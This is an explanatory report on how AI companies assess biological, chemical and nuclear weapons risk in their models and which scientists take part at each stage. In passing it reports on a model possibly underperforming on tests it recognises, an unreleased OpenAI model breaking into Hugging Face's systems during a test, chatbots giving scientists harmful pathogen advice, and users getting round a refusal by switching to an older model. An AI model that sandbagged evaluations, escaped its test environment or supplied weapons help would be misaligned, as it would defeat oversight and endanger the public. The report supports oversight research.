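# Do AI companies' biological weapons risk assessments involve domain scientists?

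## How AI companies' safety frameworks assess weapons risk

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text, much of it scientific. A model that helps a student find out why an experiment failed may also help someone make a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models therefore test them before release for CBRN risk, the risk that a model helps someone cause harm by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. Depending on the results, a company may add protections, restrict access or hold the model back.

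AI companies set out how they will assess weapons risk in public policies that tie dangerous abilities to safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have similar policies under other names, and the companies borrow from one another. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI credits Meta for some of the criteria and notes that its own reports parallel Anthropic's. Each company still defines its thresholds in its own words, and the thresholds and procedures below are OpenAI's alone.

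OpenAI issued its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI closely tracks an AI ability when it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biological and chemical capability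 meets all five criteria, as do cyberattack capability and the ability to speed up AI research.

For each of these areas, OpenAI's staff write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model could help. OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These are the levels of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance what score will lead it to suspect that a model has crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best supporting software they have, because a determined adversary would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

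The scores go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include consultation with experts, expert red teaming, in which specialists question the model as an adversary might, or a study in a wet lab, where researchers handle biological or chemical materials. If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could still occur, what protects against it, how well the protection works and how much risk remains. The committee then recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or release under different conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision.

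OpenAI's committee also considers how much risk other companies' products already pose. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

This sequence does not guarantee that scientists are involved. The automated tests always run, but the committee decides whether to conduct the deep dive. If the scores stay below the preset threshold, the committee may end the assessment without any virologist having read any of the model's answers.

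OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that low scores on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but high scores do not show that it has. Even a low score is reassuring only if the model was not deliberately underperforming. After a high score, the question is settled by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. As models get better at the tests, the determination depends more on judgement, so it matters more who makes it.

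### Helping novices and enabling new weapons

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats them almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, and the table includes its provisional treatment of them for comparison.

| Level | Ability that defines it | Harm OpenAI associates with it | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
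|---|---|---|---|
| High (Tier 2) | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, so that they can create known biological or chemical threats | Terror attacks by non-state groups with known kinds of weapon become likelier and more frequent | Put strong safeguards against misuse in place before outside release, and meet its High standard of security |
| Critical (Tier 3) | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment attached, carries out the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat without a person | Millions of deaths, with few defences available to society | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
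| Nuclear and radiological | No threshold | Judged likely to be much more severe for nuclear than for radiological weapons | Continue research; possibly heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could help many more people make weapons that already exist and that some people already know how to make. It concerns help to novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the typical novice is closer to a former biology student than to a random member of the public. The Critical threshold is mostly about new weapons. A model reaches it if it could help an expert create something as dangerous as the agents in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. A model also reaches it if it can carry out the entire process by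 itself, even if the threat is a known, regulated one.

It is hard to say when a model has reached High, though High looks like the easier of the two thresholds to assess because it concerns known weapons and ordinary people. Its definition describes what is usually called *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If an experiment compares people using a new model with people using today's internet, where search engines write AI summaries, the second group has more help than the definition allows for. The experiment could then find no uplift even though the model meets OpenAI's definition of High.

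OpenAI also did not say how many novices a model must help to count as High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the threshold might concern a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables 100%. Two competent scientists who agree about the biology could therefore look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model is High.

The same commentary takes a fairly relaxed view of biological misuse in general, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse happens. This seems reasonable for many kinds of chemical attack, but it is less reassuring for an agent that spreads from person to person, where the first misuse might be the large one. OpenAI singles out such cases by requiring that a tracked harm be immediate or irremediable.

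OpenAI's examples show how fine the distinctions between its tiers are. Tier 1, where a model offers little more than a search engine does or gives experts a minor benefit, already includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. Tier 2 begins when the information resembles what a person would learn from talking to a subject-matter expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and leads to successful troubleshooting. An assessor would probably need laboratory experience, or at least advice from someone who has it, to decide reliably which tier an answer belongs in.

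A test-writer can check a model's advice about a known agent against the literature, but the Critical level concerns weapons nobody has made, so there is little to check against. Working out the right answer would also create an information hazard, which is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm.

OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risks together, but it gives priority to biological tests because it regards biological threats as potentially more severe. It uses the results of those tests as indicators for both fields. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report published with the model that includes its safety test results, has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities but no equivalent for chemistry, though the card's "additional informational assessments" may include chemical questions. Using biological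 tests for both fields assumes that a model's skill in biology is a good enough indicator of its skill in chemistry, which a toxicologist would be well placed to judge.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Before April 2025, OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological capability along with the other capabilities in its framework. The revised framework moves it to the Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. OpenAI says that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon requires substantial, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are hard to get. Nobody can study the matter fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons and tests the refusals, and it has promised to consult national security officials on how to assess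 the underlying risk.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one category of risk, and OpenAI states there that it estimates the severity and probability of CBRN harms. But Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. The document also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore has to consider more harms, but the tiers still begin at the same level of ability.

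The argument from physical barriers is good for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological weapons, which need no working nuclear device. OpenAI has not offered a separate argument for radiological weapons. It prioritizes nuclear risks because it considers them likely to be far more severe.

### Where OpenAI's current models stand

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI classified both as High for biological and chemical capability and Critical for cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also classified Astra as High for AI self-improvement.

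In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, reviewed the card's biology results. Scores had fallen slightly since the previous model on the High-level tests and risen slightly on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that either model belongs at Critical in biology, but he is not confident about this. Part of his unease comes from a finding unrelated to biology. OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on it. In that case, OpenAI's framework allows testers either to look for a method that overcomes the underperformance or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

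OpenAI may classify a model as High as a precaution, without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a general practice of treating a model as having reached a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out. The label is therefore a poor guide to what scientists found, if any were consulted.

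No model in the GPT-6.2 release is Critical for biology, so the best indication of how OpenAI handles that level comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results "in addition to expert assessments", it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the first Astra model. It paused work on the model. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI posted on September 1, confirmed the classification and described the stronger safeguards that would accompany it. GPT-6.2, which is also Critical for cybersecurity, went on general release in November. OpenAI evidently pauses work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, and may then continue.

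In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so by August 18, 2026, when it announced a rewrite, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* for the technology site The Next Web. OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The finding about Astra prompted the rewrite, as did an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

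OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its framework. *Path to Astra* still links to the April 2025 revision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, says the company is "working on a framework" for safety documentation during training, which may be the same project. The posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no rewritten framework, and the GPT-6.2 card of November 17 still uses the High and Critical levels. OpenAI could have published the new version elsewhere or later. On this evidence, the April 2025 revision appears to be current, and it specifies no safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology.

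### Who decides

OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal, "cross-functional" group of its leaders. The company's leadership appoints members to one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members should bring "a diversity of perspectives" to the evidence on catastrophic risk. OpenAI lists no scientific qualification for membership, so it may well appoint biologists, but the framework does not require it to.

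OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. Leadership can act without it, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. For Europe, the directors of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks.

Staff below the committee organise the tests and write the reports, but in 2026 it became unclear who those staff were. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters because the framework leaves so much to discretion that it depends heavily on the staff who decide when to consult a scientist.

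### Three kinds of expert

OpenAI refers to "subject-matter experts", "independent domain experts", "academic researchers" and "external experts" but does not define these terms, which could cover people with very different knowledge.

A bench scientist does laboratory experiments, and knows which steps in a procedure tend to fail and what the failure looks like. Much of this is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A biosecurity analyst specialises in the deliberate or accidental misuse of biology, and may have no bench experience at all. Such a person can say what information is already in circulation, or where controls on materials would stop an amateur. A weapons specialist knows past weapons programmes or attackers, often from government or intelligence work, and can judge whether a group of a certain size and patience would get anywhere.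 Some people are more than one of these. (A *domain scientist*, more broadly, is anyone with research or operational experience in the field under assessment, which might be virology, toxicology or nuclear engineering.)

Judging whether a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold takes several kinds of expertise. A bench scientist can judge whether the model's advice would get a novice past a failed experiment. Whether the novice could have found the same advice in 2021 is more a question for an analyst. The harm that OpenAI associates with the threshold, more frequent attacks by non-state groups, also depends on how attackers behave, and a virologist may know no more about that than anyone else. Assessing nuclear weapons risk depends almost entirely on weapons specialists with security clearance. A company that reports consulting "experts" therefore tells the public little unless it says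 what kind of experts they were and what it consulted them about.

### Five stages at which an expert can enter

Experts of any kind can take part in an assessment at five stages: writing the threat model, writing the tests, probing the AI model, running and grading trials, and making the final decision.

Companies write the threat model first, and mistakes in it carry through to every later step. If it describes the wrong attacker or the wrong obstacle, later tests will measure the wrong thing, however precise they are. OpenAI states that its threat models draw on information from its own teams and from external experts, and the Safety Advisory Group approves them.

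When experts write tests, they turn what they know into questions and marking schemes. OpenAI is most explicit about using experts at this stage. "Domain experts" developed its biological evaluations, which cover the making of a weapon from first idea to release and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Once a test exists, the company can run it on every later model without consulting its authors again. This is efficient, but a scientist's contribution may be several years old by the time it informs a decision about releasing a model.

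Specialists probe a model through expert red teaming and similar work, questioning it directly and following up on its answers. This can reveal abilities that no test writer thought of. It requires a nearly finished model, so it has to happen close to the planned release. SecureBio, the outside tester that wrote the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), got access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. OpenAI commits to working with third parties on capability tests only if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

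Scientists run and grade experiments in which people attempt tasks, especially uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not. They choose the tasks, supervise the work and judge whether a result counts as success. OpenAI mentions wet-lab studies as one form a deep dive might take and classes them as resource-intensive. Its framework does not require it to run such a study before it classifies a model.

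The wording on outside experts is weakest at the decision stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". The group reviews any outside biologist's opinion as one part of the evidence, and the biologist has no vote on what the group recommends.

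## Which scientists take part, and at what stage

Scientists take part in these assessments. When OpenAI assessed a model that it released in September 2026, it drew on the work of dozens of scientists who had written test questions, taken the tests to provide human scores for comparison, or advised on threat models. Far fewer people seem to question a model directly before its release, and those who do may have only a few days. Company leaders make the final decision at OpenAI.

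A company that writes nothing about virologists may have consulted none, or it may have consulted several and withheld their names for security or contractual reasons. Concluding that scientists were not involved would require separate evidence, and none of the companies discussed here states that it left scientists out of a stage. Most gaps in the record therefore show only that a company did not disclose whether scientists took part. Some steps are also optional under a company's rules, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the company carried them out.

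### OpenAI's record for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released about eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 and classified as High, but not Critical, for biological and chemical capability. The card gives numbers for several groups of experts but few names. For the probing stage, the table uses GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model that SecureBio tested in April 2026, because more detail is available about it.

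| Stage | Who took part | How many, and for how long | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threat model | Virologists, synthetic biologists, researchers in AI and biology, and biosecurity leaders; also expert reviewers and OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council | 25 people at a two-day workshop; no figure for the reviewers | Participants' names; whether any were weapons specialists |
| Writing the tests | Virologists and other PhD-level biologists; SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio; academic collaborators | 36, 19 and 12 scientists sat three of the tests; 14 experts answered a survey about pass marks | How many people wrote questions; the fields of the 14 experts |
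| Probing the model | For GPT-5.5, three SecureBio biologists with PhDs | About 22 hours in total, within eight days | Whether their findings affected the release |
| Running and grading trials | OpenAI cites earlier wet-lab uplift studies | No figures for Astra | Whether OpenAI will run a new study for Astra |
| Making the decision | The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership | No figures | Whether an outside scientist advised them |

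Scientists do two different jobs at the test stage, one of which is writing the questions. For one of the four tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold, biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, then introduced realistic mistakes for the model to find. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped build another test, with troubleshooting questions that only people who had tried the work should be able to answer. Both tests are attempts to put into writing the tacit knowledge that scientists gain from laboratory work.

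Other scientists take the tests. For three of the four tests, OpenAI sets its pass mark, or "indicative threshold", at roughly the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores. One of these thresholds is based on the scores of twelve PhD scientists, and a more skilled group would have produced a higher one. The scientists who take the tests make a useful contribution, but nobody has asked them whether the model is dangerous.

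To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI asks the model to predict the results of real experiments, a task with no obvious human score. For three of the four tests, the results were unpublished, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Velocity Bio, which makes measurements for drug discovery, supplied one set of results, and an unnamed academic supplied another. OpenAI chose the pass marks for these three tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on every test, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

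The 14 people who answered the survey may therefore have had more effect on Astra's classification than anyone at the two-day workshop. But OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary and hard to set, and its description of the survey doesn't include how closely the experts agreed. There would be reason to doubt the classification if several of them would have set the pass mark below Astra's score.

The workshop was about future models that might reach the Critical threshold. The 25 participants helped OpenAI define the main obstacles facing an expert who wanted to make a new weapon, and choose tests that would show whether a model could overcome them. For the High threshold, OpenAI had developed three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shown them to selected third parties for comment. It doesn't publish the scenarios because they may be information hazards. This is a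 sensible reason, but a virologist outside the selected group can't check whether the obstacles are realistic. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also don't set out the specific methods behind the companies' threat models.

Most of the experts OpenAI describes are biologists, although its threat models also cover how lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents might behave. OpenAI doesn't mention any weapons specialists, but the reviewers or the "biosecurity leaders" at the workshop may well have included some.

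OpenAI mentions the Safety Advisory Group and its leaders in its account of the decision to release Astra, but doesn't mention any outside opinion. Under its framework, getting an outside opinion is optional.

### The experts xAI named in 2025

xAI, which makes the Grok models, once gave a clearer answer than most companies to the question of who helped with its threat model. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) listed five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help. It wrote that it had identified the steps "in close collaboration with domain matter experts at SecureBio, NIST, RAND, and EBRC".

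The four organisations xAI named do different kinds of work. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. RAND is a policy research organisation. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) describes the Engineering Biology Research Consortium as a non-profit public-private partnership whose members come from the engineering biology research community. Between them, they could have supplied bench scientists, biosecurity analysts and perhaps weapons specialists. But xAI didn't name any individuals or say how many experts each organisation provided or how long they worked, so an organisation's involvement could have ranged from a couple of phone calls to a month of joint work.

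With SecureBio, xAI also built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions before release. This requirement ties the work of outside specialists to the release decision more closely than anything in OpenAI's account of Astra. But it concerns refusals, so a model could know a great deal about dangerous pathogens and still pass.

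xAI (2026) replaced that document with a new framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026. The 2025 text stated that xAI worked with government bodies, non-profits, private testing firms, other companies and academics to find the steps where safeguards should go. In the corresponding sentence of the 2026 text, xAI simply "works to identify such inhibiting steps". The four organisations no longer appear as collaborators, and neither does the list of five steps.

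The new framework mentions experts only in general terms. xAI lists "expert interviews and/or panels and/or lay interviews" among the ways it may gather information, along with web searches and market analysis. It also says that it takes expert red teaming into account when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold. xAI notes that parts of the document follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and this passage reads more like a list of acceptable methods than a record of what anyone did. xAI may have stopped working with SecureBio and the others, or it may only have stopped naming them.

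### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares Anthropic's report on Claude 4, Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's on o3, and counts all three among the most detailed model reports of spring 2025. The companies' frameworks can show whether they have committed to consulting scientists, but not who tested Claude or Gemini.

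In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every one. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Companies earned less for writing "we may consider" than "we will". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%.

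The scores closest to the threat-model stage are for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta did well because it commits to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophe it wants to prevent and gives example scenarios. The score does not depend on who wrote the scenarios.

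Stelling and colleagues singled out xAI's framework for its detail and called its five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the leading practice in the industry. xAI credited those steps to SecureBio, NIST, RAND and EBRC. It is encouraging that the graders singled out the framework in which a company named its outside experts, but this is only one case, and naming good experts doesn't oblige a company to act on their advice. xAI scored only 5% for its safeguards against the risks it had identified. It also released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results. The grading covers xAI's 2025 framework, and the current one no longer includes the five steps.

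The graders found that Anthropic promised to seek outside input while developing and conducting its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. They gave it 10% on whether outsiders verify that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient. The graders used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind lists "relevant high-quality research" and information shared in industry forums as sources for its thresholds. Using research doesn't necessarily involve consulting the scientists who did it, although the company may do both.

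A company with a low grade may still have involved scientists. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less in private than it promises in public. They also graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could promise outside review, choose reviewers who lack the relevant expertise, and still score well.

Two of their findings are important for expert red teaming. No company scored above 10% for committing to feed red-teaming results back into its risk models, so if a virologist discovered a danger nobody had thought of, no published rule would require the company to revise its threat model. All twelve companies also scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so any freedom an outside scientist has to report bad news must come from something else, such as a contract or the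 evaluator's own conditions.

### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

SecureBio publishes the conditions of its assessments as well as the results. OpenAI gave it access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (versions saved during development) from April 2 to April 9, 2026. SecureBio ran its written tests and some longer computer-based tasks, and the model outscored the human experts on most of the written material. Three SecureBio staff members also held open-ended conversations with the model.

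All three have PhDs, and together they had 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. Their specialities ranged from viruses of the nervous system to the evolution of bacteria. Each scientist spent about seven hours with the two checkpoints, for a total of about 22 hours.

Seven hours is a short time to find the limits of what a model knows, and GPT-5.5's refusals further limited what the experts could test. OpenAI switched off the separate filter that blocks dangerous questions for SecureBio, but the model's own training to refuse them stayed in place. As a result, two of the three experts had trouble exploring the areas of virology they knew best, and SecureBio reported that it was hard to establish the full extent of the model's knowledge there.

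In pre-release testing, a virologist's expertise is most useful on dangerous viruses, the subject a well-protected model is most likely to refuse to discuss. Those refusals are a good result in a test of the safeguards, but they make it harder to measure what a determined person could extract by getting around the safeguards. SecureBio didn't systematically try to do that in April, and said it was uncertain how well the safeguards would hold.

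The experts noticed things that a written test would probably have missed. When one expert described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study that had not yet been published, a match that only someone who knew of the study could notice. In another conversation, the model misread a scientific paper and defended its mistake until the expert pointed out the error. The experts also saw the model refuse a request but still supply part of the answer, sometimes as a safer alternative. An automated marker that looked only for refusals would have counted such an answer as safe.

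SecureBio concluded that the refusals probably limited the model's help to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. It called this "a critical biosecurity consideration". OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so the possible help to experienced people is more relevant to its Critical threshold, though helping with planning is much less than enabling an expert to develop a new weapon.

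Access improved with the next model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI again switched off the outer filter and also supplied a "railfree" variant without the trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio's specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned the railfree variant. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, though the experts still had to supply judgement that the model lacked. SecureBio's summary gives no dates of access or hours of questioning, and refers readers to a longer technical report for the methods.

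#### Freedom to publish

The companies don't promise in their frameworks to leave evaluators' findings unchanged, so SecureBio sets its own terms. It lets a developer read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, which SecureBio can then remove. Developers may not cut results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio itself decides what information is too hazardous to publish, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, and commits to saying whether the cuts affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the company's to prevent the company from quoting its findings out of context.

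SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It says that payment never depends on the results and that it discloses the arrangement in its public reports. These are good rules, and SecureBio helped write the standard they follow, which comes from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. But this is SecureBio's own account of its independence, and an assessor still needs a company's goodwill to test that company's next model.

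SecureBio also takes part at several stages. It wrote the virology test that OpenAI and xAI run themselves, helped xAI with its threat model and internal test, and probes OpenAI's models before release. This is understandable, since few organisations have both laboratory experience and the ability to test AI models. But if SecureBio's staff overlook something, such as a way for an attacker to obtain materials, the same omission could affect the threat model, the tests and the probing, and the three would seem to confirm one another.

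#### Influence on the release

It is unclear whether any of this changed OpenAI's decisions. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 doesn't mention any effect on the release. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio writes that it expects its analysis to help OpenAI reduce the risk of misuse.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol only after the company had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on June 26. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological questions, compared with more than 90% for the best systems. This finding came too late to affect the limited release. It could have affected a wider one, but SecureBio does not report whether OpenAI acted on it.

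### David Relman and Kevin Esvelt

Some companies also hire scientists individually. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, told The New York Times that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its public release (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). He said that in the summer of 2025 the chatbot gave him advice on making a known pathogen more dangerous and on using it against people. He was most disturbed that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some protections after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. He didn't name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

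Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He also questions publicly available chatbots, sometimes posing as a novelist or an ethicist and often as a version of himself. He gave the newspaper conversations in which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude discussed ways to cause biological harm to people, animals or agriculture. He thought other conversations were too dangerous to share.

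The companies disputed the importance of the conversations. A Google spokesperson said the company's own biology experts had reviewed the Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, and judged the information public and harmless. The spokesperson added that the newest models would refuse the more serious questions. OpenAI said the ChatGPT example would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act.

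Sanderford's distinction is fair, and it points to the main difficulty with this kind of evidence. A transcript can show that a model gave a certain answer once, which is enough to refute a claim that it never would. It can't show how often the model answers this way. It also can't show uplift, because it offers no comparison with someone attempting the same task without a model. Even the accuracy of an answer can be hard to judge by reading it. An unnamed scientist who obtained a long set of instructions from a Google product told the newspaper that they were partly wrong but could still have helped someone with bad intentions a good deal.

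Relman could recognise the danger in the chatbot's advice because he already knew the field. This makes him a good tester, but a novice given the same advice might not have understood it or noticed its mistakes. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and most of the doubts it quoted were similar. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, thought it unlikely that an amateur could make a virus from scratch, but worried about AI in the hands of experienced people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced attackers often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, a point that a bench scientist might easily have missed. He also said that some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans.

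Newspaper accounts are also selective, since testers who found nothing alarming are less likely to appear in them, and confidentiality agreements may keep others quiet whatever they found. Because of Relman's agreement, readers can't check which model he tested, what the company changed or whether the change worked. SecureBio publishes reports under its own name, but a lone consultant seems to have much less freedom to do so.

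Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture. When reporters tried similar questions, the current model refused and offered to switch them to an older version, which discussed the subject in some detail. Sanderford said Anthropic deliberately offers the older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. Esvelt, an outside scientist, therefore appears to have gotten a safeguard changed, but users could avoid it by accepting the offer to switch models.

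In their replies, Google also said it has biologists who review worrying conversations, and OpenAI said it works closely with biologists and the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a trained biologist who wrote in January 2026 that biology worried him more than any other area. None of the three companies told the newspaper how many biologists it has or whether they can delay a release. Amodei presumably can, but his training is a poor substitute for an independent review.

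### Who checks chemical, radiological and nuclear risk

Chemistry receives less expert attention than biology in each of these accounts. All ten tests in OpenAI's table of biological and chemical evaluations for Astra, including two that it is retiring, are about biology. The three detailed scenarios behind its High safeguards each concern a pathogen. xAI's five steps and its internal test covered chemical weapons, but xAI named SecureBio as its partner for the test, and SecureBio's published strengths are in virology and related fields. OpenAI, xAI and SecureBio mention no toxicologists or chemists among the experts they describe, though some may have taken part, for instance through NIST or RAND.

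For nuclear weapons, the specialists with the necessary clearance mostly work for governments and aren't allowed to discuss what they know. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, looks after the nuclear stockpile and oversees the laboratories that design the weapons. Specialists there could question a model and recognise an answer that came too close to classified information. A university physicist without security clearance couldn't do this reliably, because nobody could lawfully show them the correct answer for comparison.

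Classification also restricts the release of results from such a test. The questions and marking scheme may be secret. Even a list of the model's wrong answers could help someone building a weapon, because they would know which parts of a design to doubt. A government laboratory might therefore give a company only a general verdict, and the company might publish even less. Outsiders may have to take it on trust that a classified nuclear test exists, whereas for a biological test they can at least read how the scientists wrote the questions and how many people took it.

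In 2025 xAI relied mainly on an argument about access. It concluded from "assessments to date" that its models did not substantially increase the risk of nuclear or radiological misuse, but did not say who had made the assessments. xAI was reasonably confident that its models had not trained on sensitive information, because international and US controls protect nuclear secrets. It also argued that controls on nuclear material would prevent anyone from acting on any knowledge the models did contain. The first reason does not address whether a model could derive sensitive information from public science, which matters more as models get better at physics and engineering. The second, like OpenAI's similar argument, is weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones.

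xAI doesn't repeat this argument in its 2026 framework, where it treats all four kinds of weapon as one category. Among the tests it may use, it now lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which presumably means unclassified questions that stand in for secret ones. With a good proxy, a company's own staff could test a model without ever seeing a secret. But only someone with clearance can say whether the proxy resembles the real problem closely enough, and xAI hasn't said who that would be.

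## Threat models and expert forecasts

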